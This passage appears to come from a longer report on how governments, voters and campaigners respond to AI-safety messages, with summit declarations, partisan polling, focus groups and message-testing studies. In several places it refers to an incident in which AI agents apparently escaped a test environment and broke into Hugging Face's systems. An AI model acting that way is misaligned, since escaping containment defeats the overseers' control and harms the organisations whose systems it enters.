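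Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, pointed out that Latin America and the Caribbean supply 35% of the world's lithium and 40% of its copper, which the AI industry needs. She wanted the region to share in the profits and help write the rules. Gilbert Houngbo, the Togolese head of the International Labour Organization, expected AI to transform more jobs than it eliminated, and he asked for spending on training and social protection.

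At a UN meeting in July, El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, described how his government already uses AI (United Nations, 2026). It has given students more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets, and has agreed with Elon Musk's company xAI to provide each public-school pupil with an AI tutor. A telemedicine service that uses AI handled 1.6 million consultations in its first six months. But in mountain villages with no internet connection, pupils who received laptops played solitaire on them. A government with these problems can easily see what it would lose if AI arrived later, but the benefit of avoiding a loss of control over AI is much harder to see.

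Other leaders spoke about harms that AI already causes. In Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1* (2026), Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, listed disinformation, hate speech, child pornography, violence against women and insecure work. He also acknowledged large risks, comparing AI to aviation and nuclear technology, which can improve life or "cast shadows on the destiny of humanity". He thought inequality was part of the danger, and noted that 2.6 billion people are still offline.

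### Why safety can sound like a rich country's concern

Lula told the New Delhi summit in Portuguese that when a few control the algorithms and digital infrastructure, this is domination and not innovation. Listeners who share this view may suspect that a safety rule protects the companies and countries already ahead. If a licence requires expensive tests, for example, an American company can afford them more easily than a start-up in Nairobi can.

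The second day at Bletchley Park gave some grounds for this suspicion. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the EU discussed testing the most advanced models with the companies that build them. Most of the ten had important AI companies or research institutes, so there was a practical reason for the selection. But none was in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, although governments from all three regions, including Kenya's and Brazil's, had endorsed the declaration's warning.

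In July, Bogantes Zamora made a more general version of this argument in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. She said the United States held roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15%. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she argued, because those who own the computers have more influence over which risks researchers measure and in which languages. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University had likewise argued that countries compete to define the main risk. Bogantes Zamora also cited an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

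The fear that rich countries will use safety as a reason to withhold technology also has a basis in recent policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration, citing national security, issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, but other governments had seen how quickly Washington could limit their access. Cuba's communications minister, Mayra Arevich Marín, complained in New Delhi that the American embargo already keeps her country from technology it needs for AI. The embargo is decades old and unrelated to AI safety, but Cuban officials will probably have it in mind when they hear new proposals for restrictions.

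These speeches are stronger evidence that the ministers distrust the countries and companies that control AI than that they reject the safety message. Bogantes Zamora asked for more safety work, including comparable tests and shared reporting of incidents. She said that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital data, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in an Indigenous language. Asking for language coverage is therefore also asking for safety. eTrade for all quoted Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, India, as saying at the UN meetings that "one of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity." A country without its own evaluators has to trust what the developer says about a model.

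### Whether the wider agenda weakened the warning

Critics say the later summits neglected the gravest risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. The final texts support him, since the warning of catastrophic harm disappeared between 2023 and 2025 while the models became much more capable. New participants can't fully explain the change, because 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which came little more than two years later and did not use the word "risk".

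The Bletchley declaration combined its warning with passages on the digital divide and help for countries that want to build their own AI, so it does not follow that developing countries had the warning removed. The United States had changed its position more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that he would speak the next day about "the rejection of global AI governance". He also said that talk of haves and have-nots distracted from adopting AI, and he offered other countries American chips, models and software. The United States might not have signed a declaration with a strong passage on catastrophic risk. It did not sign the Paris statement, though its reasons may have been mixed. India, as host, also wanted to attract investment.

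Some speakers in New Delhi still warned about losing control of AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, retold the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources. He concluded that AI needs clear human values and guidance, and he asked for safety rules that outsiders can check, a "glass box" instead of a black box. Canada announced support for LawZero, an organisation where Yoshua Bengio is developing AI to police other AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who chaired the session, replied that India would like to work with Bengio's team. Modi thus understood a central argument about loss of control and repeated it in public, but the declaration his government negotiated contains nothing about it.

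Defenders of the wider agenda reply that it brought in countries that would have stayed away from a meeting about safety alone. The lists of signatories seem to support them at first:

| Region | Bletchley Park | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 13 |
| South Asia | 1 | 6 |
| All countries | 28 | 90 |

But Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley Park, so a country's absence there does not show that it was unwilling to come. Of the 64 countries that endorsed only the New Delhi declaration, 26 are in the three regions, and at least as many are in Europe. Sweden and Poland, for example, would presumably have attended without a discussion of development. A longer guest list could account for most of the increase. Nigeria endorsed the Bletchley text about catastrophic harm but is not on the list for the New Delhi text about development, which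 is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

The wider agenda may still have affected who sent ministers and how much they cared about the result. Egypt, for example, helped chair the working group on access to AI resources. A safety summit would have offered it fewer such roles. To test the defence properly, a host would have to invite all 90 countries to a summit on catastrophic risk and see which declined.

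### Public worry and government positions

People in rich countries are not consistently more worried about AI than people in poor ones. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries that spring. A median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil. The lowest figure was 16%, in South Korea, a rich country that makes many of the world's memory chips.

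Government positions do not follow this pattern either. Americans and Brazilians are about equally worried, but the US government rejects global governance of AI, while Brazil's wants the United Nations to lead it. South Korea has the least worried public of the 25 countries, yet it hosted the second summit and has passed an AI law. The EU's strict regulation fits its public's level of worry somewhat better.

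Low worry can also mean that people have heard little about AI. Roughly half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan told Pew that they had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Many Indians and Kenyans may therefore have no settled opinion for a warning to overcome. In India, 89% trusted their government to regulate AI well, which suggests that an Indian official would be a better messenger than a foreign company.

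### The UN dialogue

The UN General Assembly has since created a forum open to every country, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This complicates the idea that safety divides rich countries from poor ones, because the difference here was between governments and groups outside government, such as companies, academics and civil society. The submissions came from every region, but people who write to a UN consultation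 mostly follow the subject already.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points of agreement identified by the dialogue's chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia. They concern AI's promise for development, unequal capacity, human rights (especially the protection of children) and international cooperation. None mentions catastrophic harm. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the subject more weight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, recalled in the session on safety that Guterres had put safety first among the four things governments must get right. Guterres also asked for common standards for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify them.

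The dialogue also receives advice from the UN Scientific Panel on AI, which presented an early report in Geneva. The Panel's September finding on loss of control is more specific than the warning at Bletchley Park. Officials in Nairobi or Brasília would also find it harder to dismiss as a Silicon Valley concern, because the whole General Assembly appointed the Panel. But the finding followed the breach at Hugging Face, so more had changed since 2023 than the range of messengers.

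In *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), Chatham House expects the UN process to help weaker countries coordinate their positions and develop shared minimum standards for safety, but not to counter American and Chinese dominance of the technology. The next UN dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Switzerland will host the next summit in the original series in Geneva seven weeks later. Its two priorities, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second priority puts safety back on the agenda, but "safe use" could be limited to concerns such as whether a hospital chatbot is reliable, and exclude loss of control.

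## Republicans and Democrats in the United States

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI in nearly equal numbers. Since 2024, however, they have moved apart on whether to trust the companies that build it. Democrats also used to trust the government that would regulate AI more than Republicans did, and now trust it less. These differences can lead the parties to block each other's remedies even when they agree that AI is dangerous.

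### Which party worries more

In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among Republicans 50% were more concerned than excited, and among Democrats 51%, according to Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.)

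The balance between the parties was new, since Republicans had been about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023 (Tech Brew, 2025). Democratic concern then rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell by nine points. These changes nearly cancelled out in the national average, which was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

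Donald Trump returned to the White House between the 2023 and 2025 surveys and embraced the AI industry, which probably explains part of the Republican decline. His return can't explain the largest Democratic rise, from 31% to 46%, which came between 2021 and 2023 under a Democratic president. ChatGPT was released in those years, and concern rose in every age group.

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 also found little difference between the parties on AI risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans expected AI to be very or extremely risky for society. The parties were almost as close on its benefits.

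Broad questions about AI cover everything from cheating at school to the end of humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow AI development, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the US lead over China.

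### The same worry with different remedies

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 both what they expected from AI and what the government should do. These are the answers by party in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the United States | 41% | 36% | 5 |
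| It will be bad for privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| It will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| It will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| It will be bad for the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| The government has done too little to regulate it | 80% | 58% | 22 |

With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points, so Republicans and Democrats may not differ at all on whether AI will harm the country. They clearly differ on regulation, and most of that gap comes from the 31% of Republicans who thought the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought it had done too much.

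A Republican and a Democrat who both think AI could do serious harm may still answer differently when a pollster asks about regulation. The Republican who hears "the government should regulate AI" may think of federal officials she dislikes, but also of a president she voted for, who says he has the matter in hand. The Democrat may want strict rules but not believe this president will enforce them.

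Confidence in the government as a regulator of AI changed after the presidency changed hands. *Americans and AI 2026* reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74% (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier Pew survey, from March 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the US (54% against 36%), and the reverse was true of Republicans. If these answers mostly follow the presidency, they could switch again after the next election, and warnings that ask people to leave AI risk to the government will always be less persuasive to the party out of power.

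Republicans and Democrats came to differ in their trust of AI companies between 2024 and 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that in 2024 about 60% of each party doubted that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans doubted it. Axios reported a similar change in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened.

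Anthropic had a gap of only one point and ranked 15th, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute may have offset the general Republican shift toward AI companies. If so, the poll partly measures each company's relationship with the president.

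### The Engagious focus groups

The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in the summer of 2026. It ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The firm concluded that one order of topics worked with both sexes and both ideologies:

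1. Harms people already see: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. A recent incident in which AI agents from OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face.
3. Possible future harms: people who cause a catastrophe with AI, people who use it to control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Specific rules, which the script presents as necessary because the companies don't take safety seriously.

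The script proposed six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and laboratories would report worrying incidents. Companies would need a "kill switch" to use in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

Engagious originally planned to earn trust with familiar complaints and then introduce catastrophic risk. In July, its script introduced the risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face breach became public, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the breach. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified.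 According to Engagious, what had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

Conservatives' dismissal of the executives is surprising, since Republicans now view most AI companies more favorably than Democrats do. But people who admire a company may assume it has its products under control, while those who dislike it may take its chief executive's warning as a confession. The groups were also too small to show much about Republicans in general. One advantage of describing a break-in is that listeners can follow the account without having an opinion of Sam Altman.

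In both rounds, conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific rules too, but some expected companies to ignore them or officials to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

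Other changes to the script seemed to help. In July, participants did not accept that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it did not feel dumber, though they did worry about children. "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better in August, slightly more so among liberals. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like a Hollywood movie, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious also tried an optimistic script, with promises of longer lives, more food and an infinitely patient tutor for every child, but participants did not believe much of it.

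The focus groups are useful for writing a message but are weak evidence that the message works. Such groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants. The firm was looking for a winning case for safety rules, and a weak optimistic script would have made the comparison between the two scripts unfair. No comparable group heard the August script without the passage on the breach. Engagious also changed the passages on dehumanisation and science fiction, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the breach. A survey experiment could measure this by testing two scripts that differ only in the breach passage on several thousand people.

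National polls also suggest some caution about how much the breach changed public opinion. In February 2026, before it happened, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after it had been in the news for months, 64% told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The two questions differ in wording, and many people may still not have known about the breach. But an event that horrifies a focus group when a moderator explains it can have little effect on most of the country.

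In the July round, participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. So a campaigner who wants laboratories to report incidents may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. But none of the six rules would require companies to stop or slow down, and people might well want a stronger reason to support a rule that did.

### Quotations without names

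In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, removed the messenger altogether. Respondents read statements about AI from five prominent people, in random order and without the speakers' names. The national results come from Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*:

| Speaker | Statement in brief | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
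| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and in favour of a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI | The country should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

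Nearly as many voters disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him, while only 18% disagreed with Altman. Toscano and Stone conclude that praise of AI has limited appeal unless it is about something concrete such as science.

The pope asked builders of AI for justice and reverence for life, which few people would oppose, while Andreessen made a much bolder claim, so the pope's statement may have ranked first because it was milder. None of the five quotations mentioned loss of control. Toscano and Stone give no results by party for the quotations, so Hawley's 44% could include many Democrats or very few. Even if many Democrats agreed with his statement, they might change their minds on learning who had said it. Showing the names to a random half of the sample would have measured the effect of knowing the speaker.

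The survey's questions on liability were closer to the AI safety message. If an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% of voters wanted major penalties for the company. Almost the same share (70%) wanted them if a chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide, but only 43% did if one gave a student wrong answers. Voters evidently can support penalties for an AI accident without thinking the accident likely.

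Another experiment tested how a position on AI could help or hurt a candidate for Congress. Each respondent read about one candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The results were less uniform for federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from regulating AI. Republican candidates who supported it lost support among voters of both parties in the states Trump had won most heavily, but not elsewhere. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The institute had also campaigned against preemption before it ran the survey.

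### Alliances across party lines

The October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, is the best-known case of left and right making the same demand. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed it. The preamble lists several fears, including people becoming economically useless, loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and human extinction. A signatory could care about only one of these.

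Republicans and Democrats describe their fears about AI differently, but they largely agree on whom to blame. In the statement that the Institute for Family Studies tested, Hawley said AI was "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argues that the heads of technology companies can't be trusted to police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Both distrust very rich men who answer to nobody. Among voters, Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to expect harm to the environment and jobs, while the conservatives in the Engagious groups talked more about China. Majorities of both parties worry about children's safety.

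Signing the statement was easy partly because it does not say who would enforce the ban. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, had to specify an enforcer when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) lists no Republican sponsors. A new federal department is the kind of remedy the conservatives in the focus groups distrusted, even though they accepted several of the tasks it would perform.

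Hawley is working with a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, on a different AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two pressed congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on it. Hawley is usually a firm ally of Trump, but this put him at odds with the president's hands-off approach, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

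### If one party adopts the cause

People who want AI safety laws fear that one party will adopt the cause and the other will then reject it, as happened with climate change in the United States. The danger comes from party cues. Voters in the Swiss immigration referendum fell back on their party attachments once the campaign became heated, and American voters could do the same with AI. Trump gave a strong cue in September 2026, when he attacked "doomers" online.

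At that point, neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Rothschild attributes some of the uncertainty to the parties, since Democrats lacked a common position and many Republicans were more cautious than Trump. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Given the conflicting results, many voters probably hadn't decided which party they preferred on AI.

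The midterm elections in November linked the issue more closely to the Democrats, mostly because of data centres. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control, and all three winners had taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The party also won both chambers of Congress. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that in some key races, voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to choose the Democrat.

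Those voters may not have been responding to the AI safety message. Someone may oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, water or noise and have no opinion on runaway AI. Polls that ask about "AI and data centres" together can't separate the two concerns. For the same reason, a party that wins votes by opposing data centres may become known as the anti-AI party even if it never mentions loss of control.

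AI also decided few votes. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, less than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their choice for Congress, and they ranked tenth of 11 issues in a Gallup poll. Yet in Ohio, 55% called them a crucial or major factor. These findings are compatible because voters can call many issues major but only one most important. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes broad regulation of AI, stresses the low rankings. AI's low priority among voters may have kept it from becoming a test of party loyalty.

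So far Republican voters have not simply followed Trump. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, Republican opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 39% in February–March 2026 to 54% in June–July. The rise is too large to put down to chance, and it happened while Trump was promoting the industry. Republicans and Democrats therefore moved in the same direction. The share of Republicans who wanted more regulation of AI also rose, from 53% to 58%, though that could be chance.

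Congress has yet to pass a major AI safety law, and not all of the obstacles are partisan. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that in September lawmakers had reached little agreement on what to do. Republican leaders had twice failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump meanwhile signed an accord with the heads of the largest AI companies that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

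Democrats disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the agenda on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027. Senator John Hickenlooper would start with independent evaluation of AI systems and clear rules for holding companies accountable, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Support for regulation is also growing among Republicans, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, which cites a New York Times report.

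Democrats will need some of those Republicans, because any AI law requires either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A first bill that only Democrats support would probably fail, and Republican voters would learn from it which side their party is on. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has long argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. After the election he rejected Hickenlooper's idea for a special committee on AI, but he told reporters he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

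## Extinction or everyday harm: tests of AI messages

The script that worked with both conservatives and liberals in the Engagious focus groups began with lost jobs and harm to children, and discussed catastrophe later. Campaigners on AI risk disagree about whether to follow that order. Some think extinction messages don't move most people, and that a campaign should begin with harms people already recognise. Others reply that people who join out of fear for their jobs will demand policies that protect jobs, and that campaigners who fear extinction should say so.

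Both camps want the public to see AI as a more important issue. According to 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk*, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat it as extremely important. The article advises readers to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly what they fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same gap between how worried people are and how important they consider the issue, but gives nearly the opposite advice.

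### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, and tend to respond to one by holding on more tightly to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly builds better AI feels unrealistic. And they engage most readily with things they can connect to their own lives, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. (*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move opinion, but many of its viewers remembered bombed cities.)

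All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiment showing that the ideas apply to warnings about AI. Some of their evidence on AI comes from Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, and hardly moved during the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers linked the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian to a chatbot. The timing is suggestive, but someone alarmed by a warning might well search for "superintelligence" or a scientist's name instead of "AI extinction".

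Surveys don't show clearly whether the public has become less afraid of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at about 60%. Both cite the same foundation's survey, so the decline may depend on which questions they compared.

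The essay also compares protests. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, the largest the campaign group PauseAI had held, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But marching takes much more effort than signing a petition, and not all the marchers came because of extinction risk. PauseAI organised the march with a new group called Pull the Plug, and a speaker listed labour, democracy and art among the crowd's concerns, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. A founder of Pull the Plug told the magazine that campaigners did not have to choose between present harms and less likely but very serious ones.

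### The case for saying it directly

A campaign that wins support by talking about everyday harms may get laws that address only those harms. An age limit on chatbots could satisfy a worried parent, retraining could satisfy a worker, and moving a planned data centre could satisfy a neighbour. None of these measures would help stop an AI system that had escaped human control. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) warns more broadly that public pressure is likely to make AI policy more reactive as politicians chase the public mood. That would apply equally to pressure from people who fear extinction.

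Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall at age restrictions. They hope that a scandal over chatbots will instead produce general rules, such as testing before release, independent audits and liability, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. In their 2026 essay, they cite a British precedent. After a girl named Molly Russell died, her father spoke out about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had pushed, and Parliament eventually passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than such content. But that law regulates online platforms, not the development of advanced AI, and they concede that the overlap between the two kinds of rules is their least proven claim.

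People who join a campaign about jobs and later learn that its organisers mainly fear extinction may also feel used. MIRI avoids this problem by naming extinction openly. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign, with a video meant for cinemas, so that people could, in its chief executive's words, "see what they're being signed up for". rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the effort but doubted that the video would convince newcomers. The video does not define superintelligence, which viewers may confuse with Trump's name for all AI. It also appeals to feelings about extinction without explaining why AI would cause it. If such a campaign fails, the reason may be this missing explanation rather than the focus on extinction.

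Extinction messages may work better on legislators than on the general public. According to the 2026 essay, three people at ControlAI, a British campaign group, used warnings of catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Unlike someone watching an advertisement, a legislator in a briefing can ask how AI would kill anyone.

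Extinction messages could also push a few frightened people towards violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But hostility to AI companies evidently has other sources too. Many strangers cheered the attack on social media, and two people arrested soon afterwards for shooting at the house reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

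### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they and their colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling.

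Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling. In a small invented example, four people see the same four messages:

| Person | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Jobs | Extinction |
| Ben | Jobs | Extinction |
| Carl | Children | Weapons |
| Dee | Weapons | Extinction |

The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Jobs gets (2 − 0)/4 = 0.5, children gets 0.25, weapons 0 and extinction −0.75. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas Ana might have given all four a 9 if she had rated each from 1 to 10.

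With 18 messages, each participant saw any one of them three or four times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. The themes came out in this order:

| Theme | Average result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and similar for all three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest participants |
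| Inequality, mental health | More often worst than best | Ages 25–34 (inequality) and 35–44 (mental health) |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18–24, who still ranked it only fourth of six |

The youngest adults' answers contradict the abstract's claim that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". For most other groups, it was the worst or second-worst theme.

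The weapons result makes it harder to conclude that people ignore catastrophe. A warning about weapons built with AI's help is an AI safety message even if it never mentions extinction. Trump voters were among those most drawn to it, so a campaigner who wants to reach them might talk about terrorists with biological weapons before job losses or runaway machines. Trippenbach and colleagues think that worries about global security at the time raised the message's score.

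Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. Different extinction messages might have changed that theme's result too.

### What the ranking leaves open

In the invented example, the four scores add up to zero, as they always do, because every "best" comes with a "worst". The scores would be the same if Ana, Ben, Carl and Dee would each have signed a petition after reading any of the four messages, or if none of the messages had moved anyone. Adding a dull fifth message about software updates would probably raise the score for extinction without making it any more persuasive.

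The Seismic test ranks messages against each other but doesn't show that any of them changed a mind, because it had no comparison group that read nothing and didn't ask anyone the same question before and after. Participants also had to guess what would move them. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme could therefore worry people a great deal without leading many of them to write to Congress.

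In Seismic Foundation's *On the razor's edge*, from July 2025, the foundation's chief executive named children, families, relationships, jobs and mental health as the reasons people care about AI. The October test then favoured two of the themes the foundation was already promoting. However, Trippenbach and colleagues believe the extinction risk is real and want laws against it, so they are not trying to play it down. They also reported a poor result for mental health, which they had expected to interest people. The more serious problem is that campaigners chose the themes and wrote the messages.

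A randomized British trial supports the same conclusion. According to the 2026 essay, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the Lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

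Random assignment makes this better evidence than the Seismic ranking. But the index also compares themes with each other, so a score of 14 could mean that extinction moved hardly anyone, or that it moved many people and the environment moved even more. The Lab had planned such experiments to give AI safety campaigners and their funders something they could use immediately, according to its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Seismic had left out the theme that scored highest in Britain, so a campaigner who followed the American ranking would not have considered it.

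Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People get angry more easily at a company that raises local electricity bills than at an AI system that does not exist yet.

### How far warnings change beliefs

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous, and then estimated the chance again.

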